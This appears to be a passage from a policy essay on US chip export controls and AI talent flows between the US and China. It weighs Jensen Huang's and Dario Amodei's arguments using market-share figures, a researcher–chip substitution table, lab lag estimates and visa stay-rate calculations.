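Huang cites Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market to support the claim that export controls speed up China's self-reliance. He says it fell from nearly 95 percent early in the Biden administration to 50 percent by May 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* reports his later figure of zero and his judgement that the controls had "largely backfired". Zero seems too low, since Faisal reports that Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

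A market share can't show how much computing power China has. Suppose Chinese companies bought 95 units of computing power from Nvidia and 5 from domestic suppliers before export controls, and 25 from each afterwards. Nvidia's share would fall from 95 to 50 percent and domestic sales would rise fivefold, but Chinese companies would be buying half as much computing power as before.

The H200 case is better evidence. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, judged that H200 sales would slow the adoption of Chinese chips, but that Beijing was unlikely to allow large-scale imports. Within days, Sacks said China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). In April 2026, Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional advisory commission that the commerce secretary had just told the Senate that China had bought no H200s. Lohn attributed this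 to Beijing's policy of promoting domestic chips even when doing so causes short-term shortages.

So relaxing the controls did not bring Chinese buyers back, and Krishnan's theory about Huawei's revenue was never tested. Huang can reply that three years of controls had already taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and that the H200 decision came too late to change this. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. One country's history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, offering chips that Beijing won't buy can't do much to slow Huawei.

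*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, a commentary on the interview, objects that Huang tries to have many things both ways, claiming that his chips are far better and yet that China has all the manufacturing capacity it needs. Patel raised the same objection, and Huang answered that people who can't get the better product take the only one available. His answer is consistent, but it doesn't help his case much, because any benefit to the United States from Chinese developers using Nvidia's chips grows with the number sold, and so does the computing power that China gains.

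### Amodei's argument that chips are the remaining lever

Amodei published his essay a week after DeepSeek released R1, when many commentators took the model as proof that the chip export controls had failed. He described DeepSeek's staff as "very talented engineers", so the United States couldn't count on having better researchers. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that China couldn't soon make enough good chips itself, and couldn't smuggle in the rest because ten billion dollars of trade is much harder to hide than one billion. A temporary American lead might then last, since AI systems can help build better ones. He concluded that well-enforced controls would matter most in determining whether only the United States and its allies had such systems, or China had them too.

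The conclusion of Amodei's argument for chip controls would hold even if its claim about Chinese talent were badly wrong. If Chinese researchers were weaker than he thought, controls would be less urgent but would still deprive China of computing power. He based the claim on one company's engineering, which is weak evidence about a whole country, but the conference counts and the DeepSeek staff lists also support it.

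Huang disputed the claim about millions of chips. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos, a model it withheld in April 2026 because of its ability to find security flaws, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power that China already has in abundance. He argued that China had therefore passed the threshold people worried about. Patel answered that there was no threshold, because a country with more chips reaches a given ability sooner and can run a million copies of an AI hacker instead of a thousand. He thought it valuable that an American company got there first and could give others time to repair their software.

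This part of the dispute is about how a model's ability grows with computing power, and the useful indicator would be how much computing power each company used to train its models. The leading American companies have mostly stopped publishing that.

The claim that controls can keep chips out is the weakest part of the argument. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips, and estimates based on where chips are located also miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If smuggled and rented chips raised China's computing power by half, it would have 30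 percent of the American total instead of the 20 percent that IAPS's shares imply.

Amodei argued for controls that the government enforces well, so an error of that size doesn't refute him, but it makes his case depend on whether officials can close the loopholes. More leakage is a reason to act if they can, and a reason to doubt that the policy works if they can't.

Huang and Amodei both have money at stake, because Huang sells the chips and Amodei's company competes with Chinese laboratories that want them. That is a reason to check their numbers, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

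### Why a better headcount can't settle the dispute

Huang and Amodei agree that China has many excellent AI researchers, but they disagree about what those researchers can do without chips. Patel suggested to Huang that the strength of China's researchers makes selling them chips frightening, because computing power makes researchers productive.

The production function for researchers and chips shows how the same fact can support both sides. In this example, the two inputs have equal weight and China starts with a fifth of America's computing power. The table shows how much China's research output would rise if Washington lifted the controls and China's computing power doubled. It uses two estimates of China's researcher headcount, 1.19 times the American one (from NeurIPS 2025) and 3.6 times (from Digital Science).

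| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling chips, 1.19 times the researchers | Gain from doubling chips, 3.6 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 90% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 26% | 16% |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is 0.5, extra researchers make chips more valuable to China, so a larger Chinese headcount strengthens the case for chip controls. If it is 2, extra researchers make chips less valuable, which weakens the case. At exactly 1, the headcount makes no difference. "China has half the world's AI researchers" therefore supports Huang's policy only if people can replace chips fairly easily, and supports Amodei's if they can't.

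Using the higher headcount instead of the lower one changes the gain by at most 15 percentage points. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 changes the gain by 49 points with the lower headcount and 74 with the higher one. Estimates of the elasticity based on company spending range from about zero to 2.58, which includes both men's positions. Even a perfect census of AI researchers would not settle the dispute, though a good estimate of the elasticity might.

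The table covers only the benefit to Chinese research, which a government would have to weigh against Nvidia's lost sales and whatever influence the United States gains when others build on its chips. Huang told Patel that America would lose its lead in chips in the long run if it lost the Chinese market. Talent indicators provide no evidence for or against that claim either.

### What the controls have done to Chinese laboratories

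Most of the evidence comes from the Chinese laboratories themselves, some of whose leaders have said they are short of chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industry and testified to a House committee in April 2026, attributed the shortage to American export controls, weaker and scarcer domestic chips, and much less capital than American companies have. He also said the shortage pushes laboratories to make their models more efficient.

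Chan's list shows why the controls' effect is hard to isolate. A Chinese start-up with a tenth of OpenAI's money would have fewer chips than OpenAI even without the controls, so they can't account for all of its shortage.

The mix of chips at DeepSeek is a more direct measure. Amodei relied on reports that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips of three models. The United States had banned exports of the H100 to China from the start, allowed the H800 until October 2023, and still allowed the H20 when he wrote. He reasoned that without effective controls DeepSeek would have bought only H100s, the best of the three. His reasoning shows that the controls changed what DeepSeek bought, but not how much worse its models were as a result.

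The effect of chip controls on results should appear in the lag between the best American and Chinese models. Amodei put DeepSeek's V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and he expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. By mid-2026, independent estimates put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind, so the lag had not grown as the gap in chips might suggest. Chinese laboratories could soften the effect of the controls by renting chips abroad and training on the outputs of American models. The lag might also have vanished if China had been free to buy any chip. The figures are therefore consistent with the controls having delayed China by several months or not at all.

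The November rule on remote access may offer a better test, because it should affect some laboratories more than others. An analyst could compare those that rented chips abroad before the rule with those that didn't:

effect = change in lag of laboratories that rented abroad − change in lag of the others.

If laboratories that rented chips abroad fell four months further behind the best American models over the next year and the others fell one month further behind, the estimated effect would be three months. Anything that slows both groups equally, such as a shortage of capital, cancels out. The estimate would still be rough, because there are perhaps a dozen laboratories to compare, and those that lose their overseas chips will compete for domestic ones and slow the others too. The comparison also requires knowing now which laboratories rented which chips. The location tracking in the Chip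 Security Act would help with that, so it would do more to settle this dispute than another talent tracker.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the controls already show signs of working. He disputes Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in making chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang had himself said in June 2025 that Nvidia was a generation ahead of Huawei.

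### Imported talent

Sheehan and Zhuang describe the United States' "pool of research and engineering talent" as one of its strongest long-term advantages and part of the reason American companies lead. They argue that the pool depends on people who come from abroad and stay. If visa rules and suspicion turn applicants away, the pool will shrink, and the American lead will eventually shrink with it. On this argument, visa policy is a matter of national security. They recommend research grants and more certainty about visas to attract foreign students, along with better schools for Americans.

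The evidence that American institutions depend on researchers educated abroad is solid. Of their top-tier authors in 2019, 31 percent had an American first degree and about 69 percent had a foreign one, including 27 percent from China and 11 percent each from Europe and India. The sample had about 400 of these authors, so the margin of error is perhaps 10 points, and even at the low end most had studied abroad. First degrees also miss people who immigrated as children, and counting them would strengthen the argument. The evidence that researchers stay is good too, since 87 of the 100 in the follow-up did.

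The link from visa policy to arrivals is less certain. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of ethnically Chinese university researchers felt that the government had profiled them by race, as evidence that American policy puts researchers off. But they also write that Chinese companies and universities now offer frontier work that was rare there five or ten years ago. The data don't show which of these reasons kept a Chinese graduate in Beijing. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that he could hardly find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University any more. He blamed the chilling effect, though the lack of applicants doesn't by itself show the cause.

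Comparing Chinese students with those from other countries helps to separate the effect of conditions in the United States from the pull of opportunities in China. In 2025–26, the number of Indian graduate students in the United States fell about twice as steeply as the number of Chinese ones. India has no frontier laboratories to keep its graduates at home, so something about the United States must be putting applicants off. This supports the argument about visas for 2025, but it doesn't explain why more Chinese graduates were already staying home by 2022.

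US policy on foreign students is unsettled. A court has blocked the Trump administration's four-year limit on stays, and a proposed charge on universities for Optional Practical Training is pending. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas aggressively, but three months later President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

Talent policy also works on a different timescale from chip policy. The AI Overwatch Act's ban would last at least 18 months, whereas a doctoral student refused a visa this year would have joined the workforce in the 2030s. A government that agrees with Amodei that the next year or two will decide the contest would gain little from issuing more student visas, but it has strong reason to keep the researchers it already has. A government planning for 2035 should care about both student visas and keeping its current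 researchers.

China restricts movement too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek had limited some employees' foreign travel. If such limits are widespread, the rising share of Chinese researchers who work in China partly reflects who is allowed to leave. Data on where researchers work don't distinguish those who prefer to stay from those whose employers hold their passports.

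### Knowledge that goes home

The argument for limiting foreign researchers starts from the same mobility. People who work in American laboratories learn things that aren't in published papers, some of them return home, and their governments can put that knowledge to military use. The best-known statement of this argument is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020 and the Biden administration kept. In it, Trump accused China's government of using some graduate students and researchers as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". The proclamation bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to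 5,000 graduate students a year.

A second tool, the deemed export rule, applies inside laboratories. Under American export regulations, an employer that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, and may need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to people with American green cards, to published information, or to research whose results the researchers are free to publish. BIS exempted deemed exports from the chip licence requirements it introduced in October 2023 and, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, accepted public comments on deemed exports until that December.

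None of the talent trackers counts the people this rule covers, because they record where a person took a first degree, while the rule depends on citizenship and residence. Many of the 87 who stayed in America probably have green cards or American passports by now, so the rule no longer applies to them. The number of researchers with Chinese first degrees would therefore overstate how much controlled knowledge is at risk. The regulations also cover chips and chip-making technology much more fully than methods for training models, so they do little to keep AI laboratories' know-how from leaving.

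Return rates can test whether keeping researchers out serves its purpose. Suppose 100 Chinese researchers want to come. If the United States admits them, s stay and r go home. If it refuses, c of the 100 do equally good research in China anyway. Count each researcher as one unit for the country where they work, but count each returnee as k units for China, because of what they bring back. Admission leaves the American lead larger than refusal does if s − kr is greater than −c, which means

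k < (s + c) / r.

The table gives the value of k above which refusal becomes the better choice.

| Of 100 admitted | All 100 would do equal research in China (c = 100) | Half would (c = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 87 stay, 10 return (Carnegie's follow-up) | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| 79 stay, 18 return (bottom of its margin of error) | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| 50 stay, 50 return | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With the Carnegie figures, refusing visas across the board would make sense only if each returnee were worth about 19 people who never left. At the bottom of the margin of error, that threshold falls to about ten. The policy would therefore make sense only if the stay rate were much lower than anyone has measured for Chinese researchers, or if the knowledge returnees bring back were extremely valuable.

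An average can hide one very valuable person, though. One of the ten returnees founded Moonshot AI. If the other nine counted as one unit each, he would have to count as 178 to bring the average up to 18.7, and some people may think a company that makes leading open models is worth that. The classic case is the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who helped to found American rocketry and later led China's missile programme. One such person can outweigh a great many ordinary careers. But Qian went to China because the United States accused him of communism and then deported him in 1955, so his case is also a reason not to drive people out.

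A better defense of the proclamation is that it refuses only some applicants, and that people from universities with military ties may return more often than others or bring back more that matters to an army. This is plausible, but nobody has published a stay rate by Chinese university. The trackers already record where each person took a first degree, so Carnegie could calculate one. If the 83 percent stay rate that NCSES found for Chinese doctoral graduates in general applied here, turning away 3,000 to 5,000 people a year would keep out roughly 2,500 to 4,150 who would have stayed and 500 to 850 who would have left. Master's students probably return more often, so the true split is likely to be more even.

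Limits harm research in ways that headcounts don't measure. The Wire China reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney studied 1.4 million publications and found that AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019. Mengye Ren of New York University told the same outlet that people worry about whether to even give a talk at a Chinese university.

### What officials cited

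Talent figures are common in the public debate, but officials have mostly given other reasons for the rules. BIS justified the 2022 controls by citing the military uses of advanced chips. Proclamation 10043 describes a threat but gives no number of students. Scott opened the December 2026 hearing with smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He cited no count of researchers. The half-of-all-researchers figure has come mainly from Huang, who used it to argue for a policy that would let his company sell more chips.

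Some of the evidence officials did use was poor. When Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200, his source was an unspecified news article he had seen that day, according to Advisor Perspectives.

The decision to allow H200 sales had a clearer basis. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), citing a person familiar with the discussions, reports that Trump saw less security risk in the sales because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. That comparison concerns the quality of one system, but the risk depends on how many systems China can get. According to the estimate Feith cites, Huawei would make only 1 or 2 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2026. If that is roughly right, H200 sales could have added a great deal to China's total even though Huawei had a comparable product. Correcting this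 error could have reversed the decision, but a more accurate count of researchers would not have exposed it.
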